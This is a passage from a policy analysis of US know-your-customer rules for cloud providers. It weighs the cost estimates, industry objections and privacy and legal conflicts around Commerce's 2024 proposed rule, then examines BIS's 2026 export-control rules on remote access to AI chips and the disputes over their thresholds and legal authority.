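Commerce's high cost estimate is about 620 times its low one, mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies it would regulate. The low estimate assumes 20 providers would run a customer identification program, and the high estimate assumes 1,837. Each company also does about seven times as much work in the high estimate, checking 1,000 new accounts a year instead of 100 and updating its program three times instead of once. Both estimates assume that a check takes about 20 minutes and costs $39.

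Commerce's estimates of new customers look far too small. In its low case, the country's main cloud providers would together check 2,000 new customers a year, although Amazon alone advertises millions of active customers. Commerce gave no source for its low or high estimate, and in both cases it expected providers to spend more on updating their programs than on checking customers. At $39 per account, a single provider that opened 500,000 foreign accounts a year would pay $19.5 million, more than a tenth of Commerce's high estimate of the cost to the whole industry.

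But $39 probably overstates the cost of checking a customer like the Polish student. Commerce assumed a manager would handle each case by hand, while the payments company Stripe has sold automated checks of a photographed identity document for $1.50. At that price, 500,000 checks would cost $750,000. The $39 estimate is too low for the Singapore start-up, because tracing its shares through a holding company would take much longer than 20 minutes.

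Commerce also counted only staff time in its cost estimate, leaving out software, secure storage and the fees of any outside firm that checks documents. It assumed an AI training report would take an average of 20 minutes, even though the provider would have to ask its customer for four years of security history. It did not estimate foreign resellers' costs, because only the providers know how many resellers they have.

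Commerce could not put a value on the benefits either, so it never compared them with the costs. It also miscalculated the government's own costs. It assumed 500 notifications, with two officials each spending ten hours on every one at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1.02 million, but Commerce printed $409,200.

### The industry's figures

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that banks pay far more than $39 to check a customer. It cited a 2022 survey by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software to banks. The banks surveyed reported spending $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each review. Most handled 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had between 500 and 3,000 people working on them. Even a team of 500 handling 4,000 reviews a month would spend about 20 hours on each. No bank spends that long on an ordinary current account, so these must mostly be reviews of companies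 with complicated affairs.

The cost of a check is much smaller relative to the Seoul AI company's cloud bill than to the student's. A $4,500 review would cost less than renting the company's 20,000 chips for seven minutes. If the student pays $5 a month for her server, even Commerce's $39 would equal almost eight months of her payments.

The Coalition also argued that Commerce had counted the wrong companies. Commerce took its upper count from telecommunications resellers, but the census category that includes web hosting has more than 17,000 entities. If each paid about $93,000, Commerce's high estimate, the total would be $1.6 billion a year. The category also includes data-processing firms that don't rent out machines, so the true number would be lower.

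The Coalition's largest numbers are weaker evidence. It compared Commerce's account estimates with the nearly 200 million live websites and the billions of people who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's internet traffic and hide where it comes from. But most of those websites are not new, many use hosts outside the United States, and one customer can run hundreds.

A member of the Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a CIP. Commerce had estimated 80 hours and $9,440. The Coalition did not name the member or break the figure down, so outsiders can't check it. But even a much smaller set-up cost would fall hardest on small hosts. Spread over ten years, $1 million comes to $100 per new account for a host that opens 1,000 accounts a year, and 20 cents for a provider that opens 500,000.

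Other commenters agreed about the burden but did not estimate its size. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the checks costly and burdensome, "especially to small businesses". BSA predicted that the Commerce Department would have to hire many employees to read yearly certifications, most of which would contain nothing new.

Commerce considered exempting small firms but reasonably concluded that attackers would then use them to avoid identity checks. It could have lowered the fixed cost instead. The draft let a reseller adopt its supplier's customer identification program (CIP), but a small host with its own machines had to write one. A model CIP that any small host could copy would have saved much of that work, and the Coalition complained that it was wasteful for every provider to create its own.

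### Customers who might leave

Friedman reported that Amazon Web Services had warned that customers might move to foreign providers or to their own machines. NetChoice (2024) similarly told Commerce that the identity checks "risk advantaging foreign competitors". In the same filing, it urged the government to rely less on Microsoft, so it was also taking Amazon's and Google's side against a competitor.

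The Coalition argued that foreign rivals would have lower costs and ask customers fewer questions. BSA added that customers would go elsewhere rather than wait for a provider to verify them, though the draft already let providers grant limited access during the checks. Neither filing includes a customer survey or an estimate of lost revenue. CCIA's joint letter also contains no figures, but German and Japanese industry bodies signed it, and their support is the closest thing to testimony from foreign customers.

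India offers a partial test of the claim that customer checks drive business away. Since 2022 it has required cloud and VPN companies to record customers' validated names and addresses and keep them for five years. Several well-known VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from the country in response. Amazon and Microsoft stayed, and both have since announced investments of billions of dollars in Indian data centres. Customer checks seem to have driven out companies that sell anonymity, but not the large cloud providers. However, India has a huge home market that those providers would probably be reluctant to leave, while a European customer can easily choose a French host over an American one.

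Commerce's rule never took effect, so it can't have caused any recent move away from American providers. Interest in non-American clouds has still grown, especially in Europe. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 61 per cent of technology chiefs in Western Europe said geopolitics would make them rely more on local or regional providers.

They and their governments usually cite concerns about American power. In 2025 European officials worried that the Trump administration might use cloud services as leverage in disputes over trade and Greenland. In May that year the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned, had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. A month later, a Microsoft lawyer told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that American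 authorities would never obtain French citizens' data.

This unease had not reduced American companies' market share by the middle of 2025. The research firm Synergy estimated that European providers had about 15 per cent of the European cloud market, the same as in 2022 and about half their share in 2017. American companies have also adapted. In January 2026, Amazon opened a separate "sovereign" cloud in Germany for customers who want more independence from the United States. Synergy's estimate stops in mid-2025, so it doesn't show whether more customers have left since.

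Allison and Triolo (2024) wrote in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that foreign governments might be wary of letting Washington order a cloud company to cut off AI customers when they did not know how it would make such decisions. The paper also predicted that the proposed know-your-customer rule would help Europeans who wanted to restrict American providers. At the time, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the roughly $180 billion global market for rented cloud infrastructure.

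The claim about lost customers is therefore most persuasive for the special measures, especially those against whole countries. BSA (2021) argued in the earlier consultation that foreign customers would hesitate to depend on infrastructure subject to such measures. A company that fears losing access to its cloud computing in a diplomatic dispute would probably care much more about the measures than about having to give its address.

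BSA also warned in 2021 that other governments would probably copy the duty to collect customer information. American companies with customers in many countries would not welcome that, but it would shrink the advantage of foreign competitors, since they would have to collect the same information.

How easily a customer could leave depends on what it rents. The student could move her server to a German host in an afternoon. A developer that needs 20,000 linked chips has fewer choices, but some exist. By 2025, for example, the Dutch company Nebius was large enough to rent AI computing to Microsoft. The logistics company in Toronto could realistically move to its own premises, but whether its machines would be less secure there depends on who maintains them.

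### Privacy and anonymity

The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group, made a broad privacy case against the rule in its letter to Commerce, *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024). Like the trade associations, it pointed out that Americans would have to identify themselves too.

It also warned that thousands of providers would be storing personal data that hackers could steal. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, agreed that the data could make providers attractive targets. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had gone through an outside contractor to obtain identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age. Keeping descriptions of documents instead of copies, as the draft allowed, would reduce the damage from a theft, but providers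 would still hold names, addresses and access logs.

To limit the damage, BSA asked Commerce to cut the retention period from two years to at most 90 days. It cited federal guidance that organisations should keep personal information only as long as they need it. But 90 days is too short for the attacks that prompted the 2021 order. The SolarWinds intruders began distributing their malicious software in about March 2020, and the victims found out that December. If the intruders had closed a rented account in August, a provider following BSA's limit would have deleted the records before anyone knew to ask for them, while a provider keeping records for a year would still have had them.

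The Consumer Choice Center's constitutional argument is weaker. The group claimed that providers would have to notify the police about customers without a court order, in breach of the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The draft contained no such general duty, but it counted cooperation with the police in favor of providers seeking exemptions, and the group reasonably feared that this would encourage them to hand over too much information.

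The Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in the records their bank keeps about them. In 2018 it declined to extend that reasoning to long-term records of a mobile phone's location, so a cloud customer might have a stronger privacy claim over years of access logs than over a name and address. In 2015 the Court struck down a Los Angeles law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. The hotels objected only to the inspections, not to the duty to keep a register, and that duty is closer to what the draft asked of cloud providers.

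The Coalition's argument about speech concerns people under repressive governments, who use VPNs, forums and file storage because these services protect their privacy. A journalist in Belarus who runs a news site on an American server, for example, may reasonably not want any company to hold a file connecting her passport to the site. If she refuses to identify herself, the provider may have to turn her away. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) likewise rejected the idea that cybersecurity requires forcing people to disclose personal data. The Initiative's members include human rights groups as well as Microsoft and Google.

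A journalist who wants anonymity already loses some of it when she pays by card, because the bank knows who she is. The draft rule would have affected her most if she used a free service or paid in cryptocurrency. Commerce could have protected some customers like her by exempting VPNs, but the Bureau had said that the rule covered "proxy services", which may include VPNs. Hackers use the same services to hide, so an exemption would also help them. No commenter gave a count of either group.

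### Conflicts with other laws

BSA and CDT both argued that the draft ignored the Stored Communications Act's limits on giving customer records to the government. BSA concluded that, for the proposed AI training report, the government would need a subpoena to get the customer's name and address. It would need a court order to get the size and dates of the training run, or a warrant if these revealed the content of communications.

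The Act limits what providers may disclose, not what they may collect, so BSA's objection applies to the AI reports but not to the identity checks. BSA suggested that foreign customers, instead of providers, report training runs to the US government, and that providers only check that the customers had done so. Allison and Triolo proposed a similar arrangement among allied countries, with developers reporting to their own governments. This would also answer many of the allies' objections. A customer could understate its computing, but the provider could check the report against the customer's bill.

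In Europe, data-protection law lets a company process personal data to meet a legal duty only if the duty comes from EU or national law. An American host therefore could not justify its file on the Lisbon designer by citing a Commerce Department regulation. It would have to show, for each kind of data, that its interest in complying outweighed her interest in privacy. It could probably do that for her name and billing address, which it needs for its invoices, but a scanned identity card and years of access logs would be harder to justify.

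The conflict with European law would have been narrower than the associations suggested, because the draft excluded foreign subsidiaries such as Amazon's Luxembourg company. It would mainly have affected American hosts that deal directly with European customers, and these hosts are often small. European law also allows identity checks in principle. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive requires member states to make domain registries collect and verify the details of people who register web addresses.

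In CCIA's joint letter, the associations also said they feared that a new duty to collect personal data, which customers might expect to reach the police, would endanger the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The framework lets American companies receive Europeans' personal data. The EU's highest court had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, partly because of American surveillance. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework, but no cloud rule was in force for the judges to consider. According to Allison and Triolo, French AI experts told President Emmanuel Macron in a report that they feared the American plans would expose trade secrets and slow other countries' development of AI.

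The Coalition also argued that Commerce's plan to publish the technical conditions for AI reports without inviting comments was unlawful. It was probably right, because the conditions would decide who had to report, but Commerce could have solved the problem by holding a consultation. The Coalition noted that Congress had barred presidents from using emergency powers to regulate the exchange of "information or informational materials" across borders. American judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. The exception would fit a proxy service, which carries other people's messages, better than a rented processor.

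### Microsoft in 2023 and 2024

Microsoft recommended customer checks for AI in its blueprint. Less than a year later, it asked Commerce to drop "burdensome and ineffective" data requirements from the 2024 proposed rule, as Friedman reported. The two positions mostly concern different duties, because the blueprint's checks were for users of what Microsoft called a "small but important" class of highly capable models, while Commerce's rule covered every foreigner with an account.

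Microsoft's objection to verifying "national identity", which Inside Cybersecurity reported, almost certainly dates from 2021, before the blueprint. The company's 2024 request therefore seems more like a return to that objection than a change of mind.

The word "ineffective" is harder to reconcile with the blueprint. If Microsoft meant that skilled attackers would give false names, they could do the same to get access to a powerful AI model. The objection is weaker there, because checks on a few customers can be more thorough, but it still applies. Microsoft did not explain in the blueprint how a provider would catch a customer who lied about a sensitive use.

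The positions come closest to conflicting over reports of AI training. Commerce's rule would have required providers to do roughly what Microsoft suggested in 2023, though only for foreign customers. The phrase Friedman quotes could cover these reports as well as the identity details. If Microsoft objected only to additional details, such as a customer's four-year security history, its view had not changed, since the blueprint didn't ask for them. If it shared BSA's preference for having customers submit the reports themselves, it had come to favor giving customers part of a duty it had earlier assigned to providers.

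Both positions also suited Microsoft commercially. The blueprint's licences would have favoured large companies, and identity checks on every foreign account would have added work across Microsoft's whole cloud business.

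## Customer checks required through chip export rules

While the 2024 proposed rule remained unfinished, the Commerce Department made some customer checks compulsory through export controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls who may receive advanced AI chips, and in 2026 it began to ask who would use them remotely. A company selling chips to a foreign data centre now has to find out about the data centre's customers.

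### Renting a chip instead of buying it

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology that leave the United States, as well as many foreign products based on American technology. For years BIS advised companies that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). For example, an engineer in Shenzhen who logs in to a machine in Oregon sends it data and gets results back, but the chip stays in Oregon. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes BIS's view as almost two decades old.

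The chip restrictions of October 2022 gave Chinese institutions a reason to rent chips they could no longer buy. In August 2024 Reuters reported, citing public tender documents, that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, both restricted. That would pay for eight H100s for seven to ten weeks at two to three dollars per chip-hour, and for less time at Amazon's 2024 list prices. Reuters noted that such rentals broke no American rule.

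The university had bought its access through a Chinese firm called Yunda Technology, so an identity check on the account might have found Yunda and not the university.

Bigger customers went to Southeast Asia, where Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by renting Nvidia chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

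The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has largely not restricted the rental of chips in foreign data centres to Chinese customers. Its October 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent company, but did not expressly specify whether this included chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre with Chinese tenants. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May 2026 that BIS could attach conditions on cloud customers to its chip licences, but had not historically done so for foreign data centres.

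### Licences to sell the H200 to China

BIS attached such a condition in January 2026, though to sales into China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review for chips below a set performance level. These include Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

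The Federal Register sets out several conditions for applicants. For example, the seller may ship no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese company that receives the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use, and the application must list remote users with ties to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is mainly worried about companies on American blacklists and users tied to foreign militaries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

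If Alibaba bought H200s for its cloud business, it would have to screen its own customers on behalf of the American government. BIS can refuse a licence if it objects to customers listed in the application, but a cloud company signs up new ones every day. Once the chips are in China, American officials can't inspect the data centre without Beijing's cooperation, so the main sanction for lax screening is the loss of future licences. The requirement for "rigorous" screening is also much less specific than the 2024 proposed rule, which listed the required details.

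Morgan Lewis reported a heated debate over whether the conditions were too weak or so strict that they made sales practically impossible. Both could be true, since honest buyers might find the conditions too much trouble while dishonest buyers could easily promise to meet them.

### Twelve million TPP

The 2026 remote-access rule, which adds section 744.24 to the export regulations, deals with data centres outside China. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know that the hardware is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) to companies from countries under an American arms embargo. These countries include China, Macau, Russia and Iran, and a company is covered if either its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in one of them.

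An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800, so 12 million TPP is about 760 chips. The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, so TPP avoids the ambiguity in Executive Order 14110 over which number length to use.

| H100 chips | TPP | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 million | The university in São Paulo |
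| 760 | 12 million | Trigger in the 2026 remote-access rule |
| 1,700 | 26.9 million | Yearly low-volume allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 20,000 | 317 million | The company in Seoul |
| 100,000 | 1.6 billion | Cluster speed in Executive Order 14110 |

The trigger is about 130 times lower than the cluster speed in Biden's order. A customer with 760 H100s would pay $13 million to $20 million a year and need about 12 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, at the 35 per cent efficiency assumed earlier. BIS was plainly looking for more than the largest training runs. It described the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips, under which a Chinese company needs a licence for even one H100.

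WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the Diffusion Rule's allowance was more than twice as large. The comparison is a little unfair, because the allowance limited what one buyer could import in a year, whoever its customers were, while the new threshold counts only the computing that goes to Chinese companies. A data centre in Osaka with 50,000 H100s and no Chinese customers would stay below it.

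TPP measures speed, so the trigger doesn't depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. Renting 800 H100s for a weekend would seem to count the same as renting them for a year, although the weekend customer gets less than 1 per cent of the computing. Egan and Heim's threshold counts total compute, so the two rentals would count very differently under it.

### Counting Chinese customers

If the data centre in Osaka rents 500 H100s to a Chinese games company and 300 to a Chinese online shop, neither company reaches 12 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. WilmerHale's account of the rule adds up the access of all covered companies, which would put the data centre over the trigger. National Law Review writes of access for "a company", which might suggest counting each company separately. Adding them up seems the better reading, because otherwise an operator could rent 700 chips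 each to any number of Chinese customers without reaching the trigger.

BIS also counts "linked data centers" together, meaning separate sites whose networks let them share resources and balance work as one. The Osaka operator therefore could not avoid the rule by moving the online shop to a second building in Nagoya and connecting the two. The definition is awkward for the largest cloud companies, which advertise this kind of connection between their sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

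The eight H100s in Shenzhen University's purchase come to about 127,000 TPP, or 1 per cent of the trigger. But if Amazon had supplied them from a foreign data centre, it would now have to add them to the chips that other Chinese customers were renting there, assuming that BIS treats a public university like a company. Amazon could do so only if it knew that Yunda's account was the university's.

The rule covers computing provided "to or for" Chinese companies, and the word "for" extends the checks beyond the data centre's direct customers. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains in the rule's introduction that a data centre can trigger the control by serving a customer from outside China who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. (The rule calls these "SI" models, for "super intelligence", this administration's term for AI.) If the Seoul company took a contract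 to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the work would pass 12 million TPP if it used only about 4 per cent of the company's 20,000 chips.

The meaning of "providing" a model is less clear. Selling a Chinese company a subscription to the Seoul company's finished chatbot may count, since the subscriber gets to use a model. If so, an operator would have to ask each large AI developer for a list of its Chinese clients and decide whether to count all the developer's chips or only the share that serves those clients. A narrower reading, limited to developers who hand over a model they have trained, would be much easier to apply and would still cover the carmaker's contract.

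### What the seller has to find out

The licence requirement depends on the exporter's knowledge, as the AI reports in the 2024 proposed rule did. To stop exporters from avoiding the requirement by asking nothing, BIS added a note to the new section that requires them to obtain information about the foreign data centre's own customer checks. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use.

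National Law Review describes a refusal more mildly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. The difference could matter to a seller who has other evidence, such as a contract showing that a Japanese bank has taken the whole building. But Holland & Knight attributes the presumption to the note itself, and WilmerHale also reports it, so a seller would be unwise to rely on the milder version.

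The note also requires the seller to ask about any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This is broader than the trigger, which counts a customer towards the 12 million if its headquarters or ultimate parent is Chinese. Holland & Knight takes this as a sign that BIS reads "ultimate parent" broadly, to include control as well as ownership.

Exporters that ship without a licence must tell the recipient that it will need permission from BIS if it later begins a prohibited use, and that it must follow the know-your-customer guidance in the regulations. A foreign company that builds American chips into its own servers has the same duties as an American seller. Export law often lets foreign manufacturers disregard American parts that make up a small share of a product's value, but Morrison Foerster notes that this allowance does not apply here. BIS can also notify a particular company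 in writing that it needs a licence, whatever the company knows.

### The exception for recommendation systems

An operator can leave out computing that Chinese companies use only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, and one that generates new content does not qualify. ByteDance, which uses such systems to choose the videos people see, is an obvious beneficiary. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS online.

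A company that uses 5,000 chips to recommend videos by day could use them to train a language model at night, and the operator would have trouble telling. Classifiers that distinguish training from inference would not be enough to detect this, because companies train recommendation systems too. The operator could look for signs such as unusually heavy traffic between the chips, but it would mainly have to rely on what the customer says. The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to tell apart, as companies build recommendation systems with the same methods as language models.

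It is unclear how the exception applies to a data centre that provides computing for both recommendations and other uses. For example, ByteDance might rent 5,000 chips for recommendations while another Chinese company rents 100 for something else. Holland & Knight describes the exception as covering the recommendation computing, so only the 100 chips would count and the data centre would stay below the trigger. WilmerHale describes it as applying when the data centre provides computing "only" for recommendations, so the data centre could lose the exception altogether because of the 100 chips. The first reading makes more sense, since 100 chips would not need a licence on their own.

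### Chips already in place

The operator in Osaka may have bought its chips in 2025 for Japanese customers and signed its first Chinese customer this year. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence. The requirement applies to whoever has the hardware, even a company that had no part in importing it.

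Operators that already provided "significant" computing to Chinese companies when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, in the regulation's words, they "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to regard anything above 12 million TPP as significant, but WilmerHale points out that it neither defined the word for this purpose nor identified which prohibition such a licence would lift. An operator that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 has not changed the use of its chips, so the rule on transfers doesn't obviously apply. It might reasonably seek a licence anyway, because it will want to buy more chips.

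In the rule's introduction, BIS also claimed that some of these arrangements had been illegal since 2023. It now reads "for an entity" in the 2023 rule to include exports to a data centre where a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the total computing. This test seems to have no minimum size. A data centre with 100 chips, 60 of them rented to a Chinese company, would be far below the new trigger but still be covered by the old rule as BIS now interprets it. BIS advises companies that broke the older rule to disclose the violation voluntarily.

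Disclosing a past deal usually reduces the penalty, but it also means the seller admits to a violation that many lawyers would dispute. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable", and the National Law Review article ridicules them. Most of the evidence of how people understood the rule at the time supports the critics. BIS had said for years that computing services were not exports, and as late as May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment was describing rented chips in Southeast Asia as a loophole.

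In June 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies needed a licence anywhere outside the United States, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. The guidance also reassured genuine data centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips if their activities were otherwise consistent with the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. An operator with a large Chinese tenant could easily have taken that as permission, though the word "otherwise" left BIS room to disagree.

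### Who now has to check whom

The new section does not generally reach data centres in the United States. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the section as covering only data centres outside the United States, although some law firms say it covers those in "any country" or "anywhere in the world". Milbank's description fits the regulations, because BIS attached the licence requirement to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. A sale by Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia involves none of these.

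A Chinese company that is not on a blacklist can therefore rent thousands of chips in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under this section. The Carnegie Endowment thinks this probably happens, though it has much less information about such rentals in the United States than in Southeast Asia. It suggests that Chinese companies prefer other countries because the American government can collect intelligence more easily at home. The 2024 proposed rule would have covered such a customer.

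American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt from the trigger. Under a separate requirement, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. If the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, the supplier can send BIS monthly reports instead of getting a licence. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for preapproved entities. The other firms leave it out, probably because it belongs to a group of countries for which, as Morrison Foerster explains, the rule only restored an earlier licence requirement.

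In those five countries, a locally owned data centre needs a licence to receive even one advanced chip, so BIS can ask about its customers before deciding. The 12 million TPP trigger matters more for American-owned data centres in those countries and for data centres in places such as Japan, which have no such licence requirement.

| Who | What they must do now |
|---|---|
| Seller of advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre | Obtain and keep information about the data centre's customer checks; warn the recipient about later changes of use; get a licence if Chinese use exceeds the trigger |
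| Operator of a data centre outside the United States, American-owned or not | Answer the seller's questions; find out which customers are Chinese or work for Chinese companies; get a licence before their use passes the trigger |
| Operator already above the trigger on 19 November 2026 | Obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue |
| Chinese buyer of H200s under the January rule | Screen remote users "rigorously" |
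| Operator of a data centre in the United States | Nothing new |

Foreign operators do not have to collect the street addresses or telephone numbers listed in the 2024 proposed rule. A Polish student could rent a server in Osaka without showing any document. Operators must know where their business customers are based and who is behind them, but a nominee owner could mislead them as easily as under the other proposals. A careless operator now risks losing its supply of chips.

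### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department its power over exports, covers items that cross borders or change hands abroad. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to assert a wider power, because BIS would be regulating a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. The firm notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud computing, apparently because BIS thought it needed the legislation.

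BIS has a reasonable case for its authority over new shipments. It has long refused exports because of what the recipient would do with them, for example in a missile programme, and asking who will use a chip remotely is similar. The case is harder when a foreign operator takes on a Chinese customer after the shipment, but the regulations already treated a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. BIS's authority looks weakest over an operator whose customers and machines have not changed since the rule took effect, because nothing resembling an export has happened in that time.

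A court may never decide the matter. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency's rule, so a company would probably have to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Most chip companies also need licences from BIS, which gives them a reason not to sue.

The government also seems to have been divided over the rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies do not normally say that someone else wrote their rules, and WilmerHale interprets the phrase as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule.

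The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and Senators David McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons sponsored a bipartisan Senate version. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Chips inside the United States are also controlled items, so the bill could cover the data centre in Virginia.

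The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the bill, but its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends widening the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure services. The Senate had not passed the bill by December 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

The most detailed early reactions to the rule came from law firms, which have clients on every side of these transactions. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies comment to BIS on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, but the rule is already in force, and operators with large Chinese customers need their licences four weeks after the comment deadline.
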